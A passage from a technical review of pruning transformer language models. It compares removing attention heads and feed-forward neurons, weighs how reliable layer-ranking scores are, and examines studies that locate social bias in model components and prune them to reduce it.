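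Size explains some of this gap. Eight of Mistral's feed-forward blocks have more parameters than all 32 of its attention parts, which total 1.34 billion. The gap shrinks when the cuts are closer in size. Removing 12 attention parts lowered Mistral's score by 3.0 points, and removing four feed-forward blocks, which together have 40% more parameters, lowered it by 3.4. In Llama-2-70B, eight feed-forward blocks and 40 attention parts are about the same size, and removing the feed-forward blocks did slightly less harm.

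Llama-2-13B gives the cleanest comparison because its heads don't share keys and values, and one feed-forward block is almost exactly the size of two attention blocks. Removing about 1.7 billion parameters lowered performance by 2.1 points when they came from attention and by 6.3 points when they came from feed-forward blocks, so size only partly explains why attention is safer to remove.

Another result suggests that Mistral can lose eight feed-forward blocks with less damage than the 53.4% accuracy implies, at least if it loses the attention parts of those layers too. When He and colleagues removed eight complete layers, with both attention and feed-forward parts, accuracy was higher, at 58.6%. The two rankings may have selected different layers, or the attention parts may do harm once the blocks that normally process their output are gone.

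*A deeper look at depth pruning of LLMs* (Siddiqui, Dong and colleagues, 2024) found the same order. Mistral 7B could lose up to a third of its attention blocks without losing accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Llama-2-7B tolerated losing attention blocks less well than Mistral 7B did, but still better than losing feed-forward blocks.

The two studies disagree on how fragile the blocks are. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* cites Siddiqui and colleagues' results as showing that Mistral's MMLU accuracy falls from over 60% to under 30% when four feed-forward blocks are removed. In He and colleagues' experiment, removing four lowered it from 62.5% to 61.7%. Both teams used the cosine score but computed it on different texts, so they may have removed different blocks. One block could account for the whole gap if only one team removed the block that contains Mistral's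 super weight. This is only a guess, but these results are hard to interpret without a list of the blocks each team removed.

Siddiqui and colleagues also tried mean replacement on whole layers. This raised MMLU accuracy by five points or more at some stages of pruning and did at least as well as training a small substitute for the layer, but it did not change the point at which accuracy collapsed.

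### How far to trust the ranking

A part with a low cosine score changes the stream's direction very little, but that change may still matter because later layers may amplify it. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove that for any set of test examples with distinct inputs, there is a transformer that answers every one correctly but gets every one wrong after losing its lowest-scoring layer. Their construction needs later layers that magnify a tiny change, and other layers that make large changes in coordinates that don't affect the answer.

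Something similar happens in real models. Hinostroza and colleagues removed single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, excluding the first two and last two, and compared the loss of accuracy with the cosine score. The magnitude of the correlation was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo has a very low score, yet removing it reduced the model's accuracy relative to guessing by an average of 66% across ten datasets.

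Their alternative is to remove each layer in turn, measure accuracy, delete the layer that matters least, and repeat. This kept average accuracy at 67.5% with a quarter of Llama-3-8B removed and the layers chosen separately for each of eight tests, compared with 59.5% for the cosine score and 70.0% for the intact model. It took 4.6 hours on average instead of nine minutes.

These experiments removed complete layers, so they don't repeat the comparison between attention and feed-forward parts. They imply that some of the damage in He and colleagues' table comes from choosing the wrong parts to remove. If the cosine score is worse at choosing feed-forward blocks than at choosing attention parts, it exaggerates the difference between them. Nobody seems to have checked whether it is worse.

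*Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of He and colleagues' work, attributes the redundancy of attention to three things: heads attend to few tokens, the vectors at different positions become too similar, and attention outputs are small compared with the residual stream. Dropping feed-forward blocks, by contrast, damages the model's ability to tell tokens apart. This fits the architecture. If the tokens in a sentence all resemble one another, a weighted average of them does too, and adding it changes little. A feed-forward block is non-linear, so it can turn small differences between tokens into large ones.

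They also found the redundancy in randomly initialised models. An untrained model has no abilities to lose, so "redundant" here can only mean that attention changes the stream very little. This supports their account of why attention gets low scores, but it also shows that a low score may be unrelated to what a part has learned.

### Removing slices of every layer

Le, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Pruning*, cut the same share of heads or neurons from almost every layer of Llama-2-7B. Their method makes a new choice for each batch of text. It runs a small sample of the batch, 5% of the texts and half of their tokens, through the next part of the model and combines the resulting activations with a running record of earlier batches. A neuron with activations $a_j$ and output vector $d_j$ then gets the score

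$$\Big(\sum_t a_j(t)^2\Big)\sqrt{\sum_i d_{ij}^4}$$

where $t$ runs over tokens and $i$ over coordinates of the stream. Neurons that are strongly active and have large output weights score highest, and the method skips the lowest-scoring ones for that batch. It scores heads by combining the same quantity over all of a head's dimensions.

| Removed | Share of model removed | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy, seven tests |
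|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 6.0 | 64.0% |
| 20% of heads | 7% | 6.8 | 63.7% |
| 20% of neurons | 13% | 7.2 | 62.6% |
| 40% of heads | 14% | 10.0 | 59.1% |
| 40% of neurons | 25% | 10.1 | 59.2% |
| 60% of heads | 21% | 33.5 | 49.0% |
| 60% of neurons | 39% | 21.1 | 52.5% |

Removing 20% of the heads does slightly less damage than removing 20% of the neurons. At 40% the damage is equal, and at 60% removing heads is much worse, even though it removes only about half as many parameters. When the cuts remove a similar share of the model, removing neurons does clearly less damage. Removing 14% of the model as heads gave a perplexity of 10.0, while removing 13% as neurons gave 7.2.

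Le and colleagues left the first three layers untouched because pruning them does so much harm. This also protects the super weight in Llama-2-7B, which is in the second layer, so their neuron results avoid one of the main causes of sudden collapse.

Targeted pruning deletes units permanently, so choosing them once is a more relevant test than choosing them afresh for each batch. When Le and colleagues chose units once, from sample text, and removed 40%, their score gave a perplexity of 15.4 for heads and 10.9 for neurons. Two other scores gave 17.7 and 21.1 for heads, and about 11 for neurons. Choosing afresh for each batch had lowered the perplexity for heads to 10.0 but made little difference for neurons. Which heads can be removed from Llama-2-7B apparently depends more on the text than which neurons can, and this is a reason not to target heads for permanent pruning.

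The order varies between models. In OPT-13B, removing 40% of the heads gave a perplexity between 11.6 and 13.2, compared with 11.6 for the intact model. Removing 40% of the neurons gave 25.1 to 27.5. Llama's feed-forward blocks have gates and OPT's do not. If gates made neurons harder to remove, we would expect Llama to degrade more from losing neurons, but it degraded less. The models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about gates, but better evidence that no general rule about heads and neurons holds across models.

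A further experiment kept the total cut fixed. Le and colleagues ran FLAP, An and colleagues' method, with and without a step in its published code that squares the scores of attention units, which shifts the cut towards neurons. At a 40% cut of Llama-2-7B, FLAP without squaring removed 35% of the attention weights and 43% of the feed-forward weights, and perplexity was 38.9. With squaring, it removed 18% and 53%, and perplexity was 29.1. Shifting the cut towards neurons also helped in Llama-2-13B at 40%, and in Llama-2-7B at 20%, where the method removed hardly any attention. In Llama-2-13B at 20%, however, it raised perplexity slightly, from 7.5 to 7.7.

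MultiPruner, a compression method that removes both whole parts and slices, also cuts feed-forward neurons more heavily than attention heads. Its preferred split puts 52% of the cut on feed-forward neurons and 4% on heads. In a model like Llama-2-7B, a split in proportion to parameters would put only about twice as much on the neurons as on the heads.

### Concentrated cuts and spread cuts

Much of the spare capacity in attention seems to be in particular layers, mostly later ones, that can be removed entirely. In feed-forward blocks, it seems to be spread across the network: most blocks have some neurons the model can do without, but few blocks can be removed whole.

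When He and colleagues removed eight of Llama-2-13B's 40 feed-forward blocks, or 20% of its feed-forward parameters, average accuracy fell by 6.3 points. Le and colleagues tested two methods that spread a 20% cut over the same model, and accuracy fell by 1.6 points with FLAP and 1.2 with an adapted version of Wanda. These methods lost much less accuracy even though they removed more of the model in total, since they cut heads as well as neurons. The two studies used overlapping but not identical tests, which is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

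Attention shows the opposite pattern. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* reports results for Llama-2-7B with 12 of its 32 attention parts removed, chosen by the cosine score. Accuracy fell by an average of about 2 points on the four question sets that Le and colleagues also used (two of science questions, one of elementary science facts and one of yes-or-no reading questions). It fell by about 4.7 points when Le and colleagues made a cut of almost the same size, removing 40% of the heads from nearly every layer, even though their method could choose different heads for each batch. The comparison is approximate because the studies score some of the questions differently.

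| | Concentrated in whole layers | Spread over most layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | late layers can go at little cost | damage rises steeply above 20% |
| Feed-forward | heavy damage after a few blocks | milder damage, except in OPT-13B |

The finding that feed-forward blocks are fragile therefore applies only to removing whole blocks. At the other extreme, Martra and colleagues removed 40 neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, or 0.03% of the model's neurons. The smallest slice that Le and colleagues tested was 20%.

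However, compression results can't show that such a cut is safe, because compression methods remove the units that matter least, while targeted pruning may remove some of the most active ones. Random removal would be a fairer guide. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka randomly removed 30% of GPT-2's neurons, its perplexity rose less than when they removed 30% of its attention heads.

### Which abilities survive

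Average accuracy hides large differences between tests. When Mistral lost eight feed-forward blocks, its accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, fell from 83.2% to 33.6%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it stayed at 66.8%. Removing slices of layers also affects tests unevenly. Llama-2-7B scored 42.2% on HellaSwag with 60% of its heads removed and 55.3% with 60% of its neurons removed. On PIQA, a test of practical reasoning about everyday objects, the scores were 71.4% and 71.1%.

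Tasks that require a model to write out a solution seem to be the most sensitive to layer removal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that removing a single whole layer could noticeably reduce accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, while accuracy on MMLU held up. The cosine score explains part of this loss. When Hinostroza and colleagues instead chose layers by their effect on GSM8K itself, they could remove two from Llama-3-8B with little damage.

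Removing a layer can improve performance on one task and reduce it on another. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on maths problems by about 25% and lowered it on coding problems by about 6%. This is mildly encouraging for targeted pruning, because a cut can affect one ability much more than another. But it also means that a pruning method can look harmless because it was tuned on the same tests used to report its results. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose layers using ordinary web text instead of a mixture of the eight tests, the pruned model's average score fell from 65.0% to 50.2%.

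Improving perplexity doesn't guarantee better answers either. Siddiqui and colleagues ranked layers by their Shapley value, which averages the effect of removing a layer over many combinations of other removed layers. Pruning by rankings based on the model's prediction error kept that error lower than pruning by cosine score, but accuracy on MMLU dropped drastically. The Shapley rankings led to removing layers mostly from the first half of the network, whereas the cosine score led to removing layers from the second half.

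Removing neurons can also improve some abilities. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025), a study of Llama-3.2 models with narrower feed-forward blocks, reports that factual knowledge fell while instruction-following improved. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing neurons simply destabilises a model. If the aim was to remove a bias, however, the loss of knowledge would still be damage beyond the target.

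### Calibration and explanations after attention pruning

Even where removing attention leaves accuracy intact, other properties can change. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* covers five models and eight datasets, with up to 16 attention parts removed from each model. One of the properties is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

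$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. If a model is 90% confident in 100 answers and 70 are right, that group has a gap of 0.2.

Pruning worsened calibration in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the exceptions involved Qwen-3 models, whose calibration tended to improve on sentiment tests. A small change in the logits can alter a model's confidence without changing its top answer, so calibration can change while accuracy stays the same.

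The paper also tests whether explanations of a model's answers remain faithful, meaning that they identify the words that drive those answers. Two standard methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, estimate each word's influence by varying the input. Comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, is how far the model's confidence drops when the words ranked most influential are deleted. A large drop suggests that the explanation found the right words. The paper reports that explanations became less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method.

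Removing eight attention parts from Llama-2-7B lowered accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions only slightly, from 77.7% to 76.5%, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.282 to 0.112.

Some of this decline may come from the measure. Suppose deleting the top words lowers a model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, a drop of 0.4. If pruning halves both values, to 0.45 and 0.25, the drop is only 0.2, even though the words' relative influence is unchanged. The paper acknowledges that lower overall confidence could contribute to the decline.

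Some of the changes also look erratic. With one attention part removed, Llama-3-8B's comprehensiveness on the same reading questions fell from 0.384 to 0.088, while its accuracy barely changed. With four parts removed, including that one, comprehensiveness was back up to 0.342. The later removals might have cancelled the effect of the first, but noise or an error in one run is at least as likely.

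The accuracy results are a more direct reason for caution in studies of bias. Removing a single attention part from Mistral raised its accuracy at classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative from 68.9% to 79.0% on one set, but lowered it from 85.8% to 77.7% on another. The cut probably shifted the model's preference between the two answer words, which helped with one prompt and hurt with the other, since the model is unlikely to have become both better and worse at judging reviews. Across the paper's datasets, accuracy fluctuated most where the answers were only about one token long. Many bias tests compare the probabilities of two short words, such as "he" and "she", and a cut could shift those scores in the same way without changing any association between gender and occupation.

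The paper removed no feed-forward blocks, so it can't show whether pruning them would do more or less harm to calibration and explanations. But it weakens the case for treating attention as the safe part to prune, because that case rests largely on accuracy.

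## What correlations between feed-forward blocks and bias show

Researchers who prune a model to reduce bias usually choose which units to remove by scoring how strongly each unit's activity correlates with biased output. Such scores have linked feed-forward blocks to stereotypes in several models. But a unit's activity can correlate with a bias without causing it, so a high score is weak evidence that the unit causes the bias until someone changes the unit and measures the output again.

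### How researchers measure bias

StereoSet pairs a stereotyped sentence with an anti-stereotyped one. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", with "diligent" replacing "lazy" in the anti-stereotyped version. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no preference.

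BBQ asks multiple-choice questions about two social groups, such as whether the girl or the boy is bad at maths, and offers "unknown" as a third answer. Its bias score, as Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Mediator*, define it, is

$$s = 2\cdot\frac{\text{answers that match the stereotype}}{\text{answers other than "unknown"}} - 1$$

If a model names a group 100 times and 70 of those answers match the stereotype, the score is 0.4. For questions whose context doesn't give the answer, researchers also multiply the score by the share of wrong answers.

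WinoBias tests how pronouns interact with occupations. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) turns it into a completion task, comparing the probabilities of "was caring" and "was screaming" after "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". HolisticBias inserts hundreds of terms for social groups into sentence templates so that researchers can compare a model's responses to each term.

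A model that answered at random would score 50% on StereoSet and zero on BBQ, just like a perfectly fair one. StereoSet therefore has a combined score, which D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, gives as

$$\mathrm{iCAT} = \mathrm{LMS}\times\frac{\min(\mathrm{SS},\,100-\mathrm{SS})}{50}$$

LMS is the percentage of examples in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to one with an unrelated word. A fair and fluent model would score 100, while random answers would score about 50.

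Scores for small categories also change for reasons unrelated to attempts to reduce bias. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models that differed only in the random seed used for training. On CrowS-Pairs, another set of paired sentences, the models' overall scores differed by at most 3.9 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.4 points.

### Contrast scores in GPT-2

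The simplest way to link a unit to a bias is to compare its activations on matched text. D'Souza did this in GPT-2 Small. If a unit's activation is $a_s$ on the stereotyped word, $a_a$ on the anti-stereotyped word and $a_u$ on the unrelated word, its contrast score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_s}{a_a}+\frac{a_s}{a_u}\right)$$

averaged over the sentences about one target, such as a nationality or an occupation. A high score can establish that a unit responds differently to different words. It can't establish that the difference has anything to do with stereotypes, or that later layers use it.

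The feed-forward units D'Souza scored are coordinates of each block's output, as in Yan and colleagues' experiments. D'Souza calls all the scored units neurons, but a high score for one of these coordinates doesn't identify a hidden neuron to prune. Of the 200 highest-scoring feed-forward coordinates, 33 were in layer 4 (counting from 0), about twice as many as an even spread over the 12 layers would give. The highest score was about 708,000.

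Scores that large come from dividing by numbers close to zero. If $a_s$ and $a_u$ are both 0.5 and $a_a$ is 0.001, the score is 250.5. A negligible change in $a_a$, to −0.001, makes the score −249.5. If two activations were independent draws from the same normal distribution centered on zero, their ratio would exceed 10,000 about once in 31,000 draws, and averaging several such ratios would not make extreme values rarer. D'Souza scored 9,216 feed-forward coordinates separately for many targets, so some scores in the tens of thousands could arise by chance.

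Averaging ratios also inflates the score. Suppose a unit's activations on the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped words are 2 and 1 in one sentence and 1 and 2 in another. The unit has no overall preference, but the average ratio is $(2+0.5)/2 = 1.25$. D'Souza treats an average of 1 as no contrast, so a unit can look contrastive without favouring stereotypes. The token embeddings, which carry no information about the rest of the sentence, had a median score of about 3, compared with about 2 for the feed-forward outputs, so much of the contrast probably comes from differences between the words themselves.

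The causal test was negative. D'Souza zeroed the 100 highest-scoring feed-forward coordinates one at a time and measured the likelihood of the stereotyped completion. The likelihood fell by 0.03% on average, and it rose for 41% of the coordinates. The paper's results table gives the largest fall as 0.38%, but its text gives 2.38%.

D'Souza concludes that stereotypes are spread over many redundant units. That may be true, but a poor scoring method would produce the same result. The top coordinates score highly because the denominator is tiny, not because the numerator is large, so they may be ordinary coordinates that contribute little to any prediction. The test also tracked only the stereotyped completion, so it would have missed a change in the model's preference between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped completions.

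### Probes across 32 blocks

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from a model's activations. Xiao and colleagues trained one for each of the 32 feed-forward blocks in LLaMA-2-Chat 7B. For each of nine attributes, such as age or religion, they had ChatGPT list 100 stereotyped concepts and write ten sentences per concept, and they cut each sentence off just before the group's name. One resulting prompt is "The violence was carried out by a". They recorded the output $m_l$ of block $l$ at the last token, along with the probability the model gave to each social group $g_1,\dots,g_n$ as the next word. The probe $f_\theta$ is a two-layer network with weights

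$$\theta_l = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(m_l),\,y)\big], \qquad y = \big(P(g_1\mid x),\dots,P(g_n\mid x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between the probe's probabilities and the model's.

If a probe succeeds, the block's output contains information about which group the model will name. Xiao and colleagues rated the probes by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. F1 tended to rise with depth, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that the middle and deeper blocks encode most stereotype associations. For physical appearance, the best nine blocks averaged 0.92. The average across all 32 was 0.85, so the other 23 averaged about 0.82. The probes therefore found the information in almost every block, which gives little reason to single out particular ones.

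High scores are also likely for reasons unrelated to where a bias is stored. The probe's target is the model's own next-word prediction, and late blocks add directly to the stream from which the model computes that prediction. The ten sentences about each concept are also very similar. Xiao and colleagues set aside 20% of the data for validation and don't mention keeping concepts separate, so most validation sentences probably had close matches in the training set. A probe could then score well by associating "violence" with the group that usually followed it. They also didn't train probes on attention outputs, so the results can't show that feed-forward blocks hold more of this information than attention does.

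Their intervention is better evidence. While the model answered BBQ questions, they adjusted the outputs of the nine blocks with the highest F1 until the probes predicted nearly equal probabilities for all groups. On questions about age, the bias score fell from 4.52% to 0.35% where the context settled the answer and from 11.86% to 0.07% where it didn't. Random changes to the same blocks left these scores at 3.96% and 11.92%. The probes had therefore found directions that affect the output.

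However, a score near zero can also come from guessing. After the intervention, accuracy was 37.5% on the age questions and 32.6% on the religion questions, compared with 33.3% for picking one of three answers at random. Xiao and colleagues report that the method lowered BBQ accuracy by 3.63% on average, partly because the model rejected stereotyped answers that the context showed to be correct. They also report that its MMLU scores matched the original model's to two decimal places in every category, which is odd for a procedure that begins by adding random noise.

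D'Souza's experiment on attention shows that the dimensions a probe uses to detect stereotypes can have little effect on the model's own bias. A probe on the outputs of GPT-2's heads could pick out the stereotyped sentence in a pair 73% of the time. Removing about 400 head dimensions from the probe's input reduced it to guessing, but zeroing those dimensions in GPT-2 itself moved the stereotype score only from 55.97% to 55.85%. A probe on the token embeddings alone also reached 73%, so the attention probe may have learned little more than which words tend to appear in stereotypes.

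### Causal tracing

Causal tracing changes activations and measures the effect on the output. Yahia and colleagues run each StereoSet sentence three times. The clean run is normal. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embedding of the word for the social group, which weakens the cue for the stereotype. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but return one activation to its clean value. If $D$ is the average gap in log-probability between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, the effect of that activation is

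$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the gap is 0.30 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.20 after restoration, the effect is $0.15/0.25 = 0.6$.

A high value means that restoring the activation is enough to bring back part of the preference. Removing the activation from the intact model might still not reduce the preference, because other components may carry the same signal or compensate for the loss. The values are also not shares of the bias, since two activations can both score 0.6. When Yahia and colleagues restore only feed-forward blocks, they restore five or seven neighbouring blocks together, so the results can't identify a single block, let alone a neuron.

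Vig and colleagues pioneered this kind of analysis for gender bias in GPT-2. They swapped between "nurse" and "man" prompts instead of adding noise, and measured the odds of "he" against "she". Yan and colleagues later used the same swap and measure. In a GPT-2 model with random weights, the effect was about a thousandth of its size in the trained model, so the model acquires it in training.

In GPT2-small, swapping 4% of the "neurons" matched the effect of swapping all of them, and 57% of that set came from the embedding layer or the first layer. The "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream at the occupation word, so the result isn't specific to feed-forward blocks. It also concerns gender more than stereotypes, because "man" is male by definition and a model needs the information the swap introduces to choose ordinary pronouns.

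Vig and colleagues tested heads on WinoBias by changing only their attention weights. Changing ten of GPT2-small's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the strongest heads were in the middle layers. The heads' separate effects also nearly added up to their combined effect, while the neurons' separate effects summed to 4.0, compared with 112.3 when the neurons were swapped together. Some of that gap is an artefact of the odds ratio, as in Yan and colleagues' results. *What Changed?* (2022), a follow-up on versions of GPT-2 with reduced bias, suggests that the neuron results are more stable than the head results. It reports that neuron effects are concentrated in the embedding and first layer, while the layers containing the top heads vary from model to model.

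Two later studies traced the effects of feed-forward blocks specifically. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) found the strongest gender effects in LLaMA's blocks up to layer 15, and again between 65% and 93% of the way through the network. Effects for attention were more diffuse, and the paper infers that they mainly reflect bias from the feed-forward blocks. But they could equally be diffuse because many attention heads each carry a little of the bias.

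*Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) used editing to test its tracing results, which had pointed to the bottom feed-forward blocks. It changed the output matrices of those blocks in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J-6B, Llama-7B and Llama-13B. This worked better than editing six middle or six top layers, on tests of both gender bias and general ability. The result supports targeting the bottom layers, but it doesn't show that deleting part of their feed-forward blocks would also work.

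The newest tracing study, by Yahia and colleagues in November 2026, covers gender, race and occupation in four small models. For three of them, they compared the base and instruction-tuned versions and found very similar patterns across layers. Activations from one version restored the preference in the other about as well as the model's own activations did. A location found in a base model is therefore likely to hold for its chat version. They also found that OLMo 2 1B's bias scores rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, around when its gains on general language tests began to level off. They conjecture that the model learns stereotypes and general language ability from the same word co-occurrence patterns, which would make it hard to remove one without affecting the other.

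*It's How You Ask* (2026) studies a different kind of gender bias, in which wording associated with one gender changes the model's response. It swapped whole layers on 1,034 pairs of prompts in a 28-layer model and found the largest changes in layers 0 to 7. The measured change fell only from about 6.6 at its peak to 5.4 at layer 22, and it includes any change in the output, biased or not.

The studies disagree about depth:

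| Study | Model | What it scored | Strongest signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 | residual stream coordinates | embedding and first layer |
| *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* | LLaMA | feed-forward blocks | up to layer 15, and 65–93% of depth |
| *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* | GPT-J, Llama | feed-forward blocks | bottom layers |
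| Xiao and colleagues | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | feed-forward block outputs | middle and deeper layers |
| D'Souza | GPT-2 Small | coordinates of feed-forward block outputs | layer 4 of 0–11 |
| *It's How You Ask* | 28-layer model | whole layers | layers 0–7 |

Some of this disagreement may come from the studies examining different tokens. Vig and colleagues changed activations at the occupation word, where early layers identify the word. Xiao and colleagues recorded them at the last token, where late layers determine the next word. Both could be right about different stages of the same process, which would fit the two bands in LLaMA. But someone pruning feed-forward neurons would get a different list of layers from each study.

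### An audit of attention head scores

Researchers have checked scores for attention heads more thoroughly. An early method, from Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, multiplies each head's output by a mask $m$ that equals 1 and scores the head by

$$b = \frac{\partial\,|\mathrm{SEAT}|}{\partial m}$$

SEAT measures how much closer words such as "emotional" lie to female words than to male ones in the model's final representations. A positive score for a head predicts that turning it down would reduce this association. Choosing heads by SEAT and then judging the result by SEAT would be circular. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) credits Yang and colleagues with checking their results on an independent measure, and finds that later researchers dropped the practice.

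Alam's audit, from November 2026, examines a newer method called DiffHeads. It asked Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play a role and choose between two groups, for example whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counted as unfair if it chose a group and as fair if it declined. The method scores head $h$ by

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\max\big(0,\ W_O^h z_r^h\cdot \bar v\big)^2$$

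where $R$ is the set of response tokens and $\bar v$ is a reference direction built from the response itself. The score is high when a head writes strongly in that direction. Alam computed it separately for unfair and fair answers and selected the heads in the top 20 for unfair answers but not for fair ones, which gave ten heads per model.

As a check, Alam ignored fairness and compared the scores on long and short answers instead. Across all heads, this length contrast correlated with the fairness contrast at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Nine of Qwen's top ten heads were also among the ten whose scores leaned most towards short answers. The method seemed to have found heads that respond to short answers, since choosing a group takes fewer words than declining to. Four further checks supported this interpretation.

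An experiment then overturned this explanation. Alam kept Qwen's ten heads fixed and asked the same 60 questions with four different prompts: the original direct and step-by-step versions, one that requested a detailed explanation and one that requested a single short sentence. This produced long unfair answers and short fair ones, which the original data had lacked. Pooled across prompts, score and length still had a correlation of −0.758. Within single prompts, only the direct answers showed a strong link with length:

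| Prompt | Correlation of score with length | Correlation of score with unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.68 | 0.78 |
| Step by step | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.28 | 0.39 |
| One short sentence | −0.03 | about 0.7 |

The short answers averaged ten tokens, and length explained only 1% of the variation in their scores. The pooled correlation arose mainly because the prompts differed in both average length and average score. The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation, compared with 52% for length and fairness together.

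The remaining correlation with unfairness doesn't prove that the heads encode bias. In 59 of the 60 short answers, the unfair label coincided with the presence of a group's name, partly because the labelling rule requires a group's name for an answer to count as unfair. The heads might respond to the name, to the act of choosing or to a stereotype, and these data aren't enough to distinguish the three.

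### What happened when Alam removed the heads

Alam then zeroed the selected heads while the models answered 80 new questions. The description of DiffHeads doesn't specify which layer the reference direction should come from, so Alam tried both the final layer and each head's own layer. On Qwen, the two versions had only two heads in common. The unfairness rate leaves out answers that the labelling rule couldn't classify.

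| Model | Reference direction | Unfair before | Unfair after | Unfair to fair | Fair to unfair | Unclassifiable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | final layer | 76.2% | 77.5% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen | own layer | 76.2% | 87.3% | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama | own layer | 70.8% | 79.5% | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama | final layer | 70.8% | 58.2% | – | – | 25 |

Removing the heads didn't reduce unfairness in any usable case. With the own-layer version, Qwen became significantly more unfair, and the other two usable cases became slightly more so.

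The one apparent improvement, in the last row, came from a damaged model. Alam excluded the result because 25 of the 80 answers (31%) were unclassifiable. Counting those answers as "not unfair" would have made the rate look even better, at 40%. The same problem was clearer in an earlier set of 100 questions. After Alam removed a random set of heads, 19 answers changed from unfair to fair, but 14 of them were broken text, with errors such as "the the", which the labelling rule had counted as a refusal to choose. The improvement disappeared when Alam dropped the broken answers.

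The effects of random sets of heads also varied widely. Alam drew ten sets for each model from the same layers as the selected heads and discarded those that left more than 20% of answers unclassifiable. The remaining sets gave unfairness rates from 64% to 100% in Qwen and from 60% to 89% in Llama. A study that compares its selected heads with only one random set could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on which set it draws. The prompt's wording mattered more than the selected heads did. Dropping the role-play instruction reduced Qwen's unfairness from 96.7% to 18.0% on another set of questions.

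As a positive control, Alam removed other heads chosen by a similar procedure. This changed behaviour consistently in both models, so the experiment could detect effects of this kind. But the replication was small, identifying heads from 60 questions compared with 2,516 in the original work. Alam also ran both models with weights rounded to 4 bits. DiffHeads might work better at full scale, and other heads might still carry bias.

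### From heads to neurons

Alam didn't test feed-forward neurons, but some of the problems apply to any unit. Any score that compares fair with unfair answers will also pick up whatever else separates them, including length, group names and the prompt. Matched sentences remove the difference in length, but as Alam also points out, if only one word changes, a unit that responds to that word looks the same as one that responds to the stereotype. D'Souza's high scores for plain token embeddings are an example of this.

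Broken text can be mistaken for fairness, whatever caused it. The risk may be greater when pruning neurons, since pruning only ten was enough to damage Llama-3.2-1B in Qin and colleagues' test. Tests of random neuron sets also require several draws, because the effects of such sets varied widely in the same model.

It is still unknown whether neuron scores would depend mainly on the prompt, as head scores did, and no one appears to have measured how much a bias score varies across random sets of feed-forward neurons from matched layers. Xiao and colleagues came closest by randomly changing block outputs, but they changed whole outputs and deleted nothing. Pruning experiments such as Martra and colleagues' are a more direct test because they delete hidden neurons and then measure the bias.

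## Pruning to reduce bias: heads and neurons compared

Most researchers who prune a model to reduce bias remove attention heads, and this usually lowers the bias score they target. Fewer have removed neurons, with mixed results, but the one team that tried both on the same prompts got better results with neurons. A bias score can also fall because pruning has damaged the model's writing, as in Alam's audit.

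### Scoring each head twice

Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, measure bias through toxicity. They prompt a model with sentences from HolisticBias, such as "I'm a trans girl", and a classifier rates the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. Dasu and colleagues, who use the same approach, write the score as

$$\mathrm{bias} = \sum_g |\bar T - T_g|$$

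where $T_g$ is the average toxicity for subgroup $g$ and $\bar T$ is the average over all subgroups. Two subgroups with toxicities of 0.6 and 0.8 have an average of 0.7, which gives a bias of 0.2.

Zayed and colleagues' method, FASP, measures the model with and without each head $h$ and computes two scores:

$$z_{\mathrm{bias}}(h) = \mathrm{bias}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{bias}_{\text{without}}, \qquad z_{\mathrm{ppl}}(h) = \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{without}}$$

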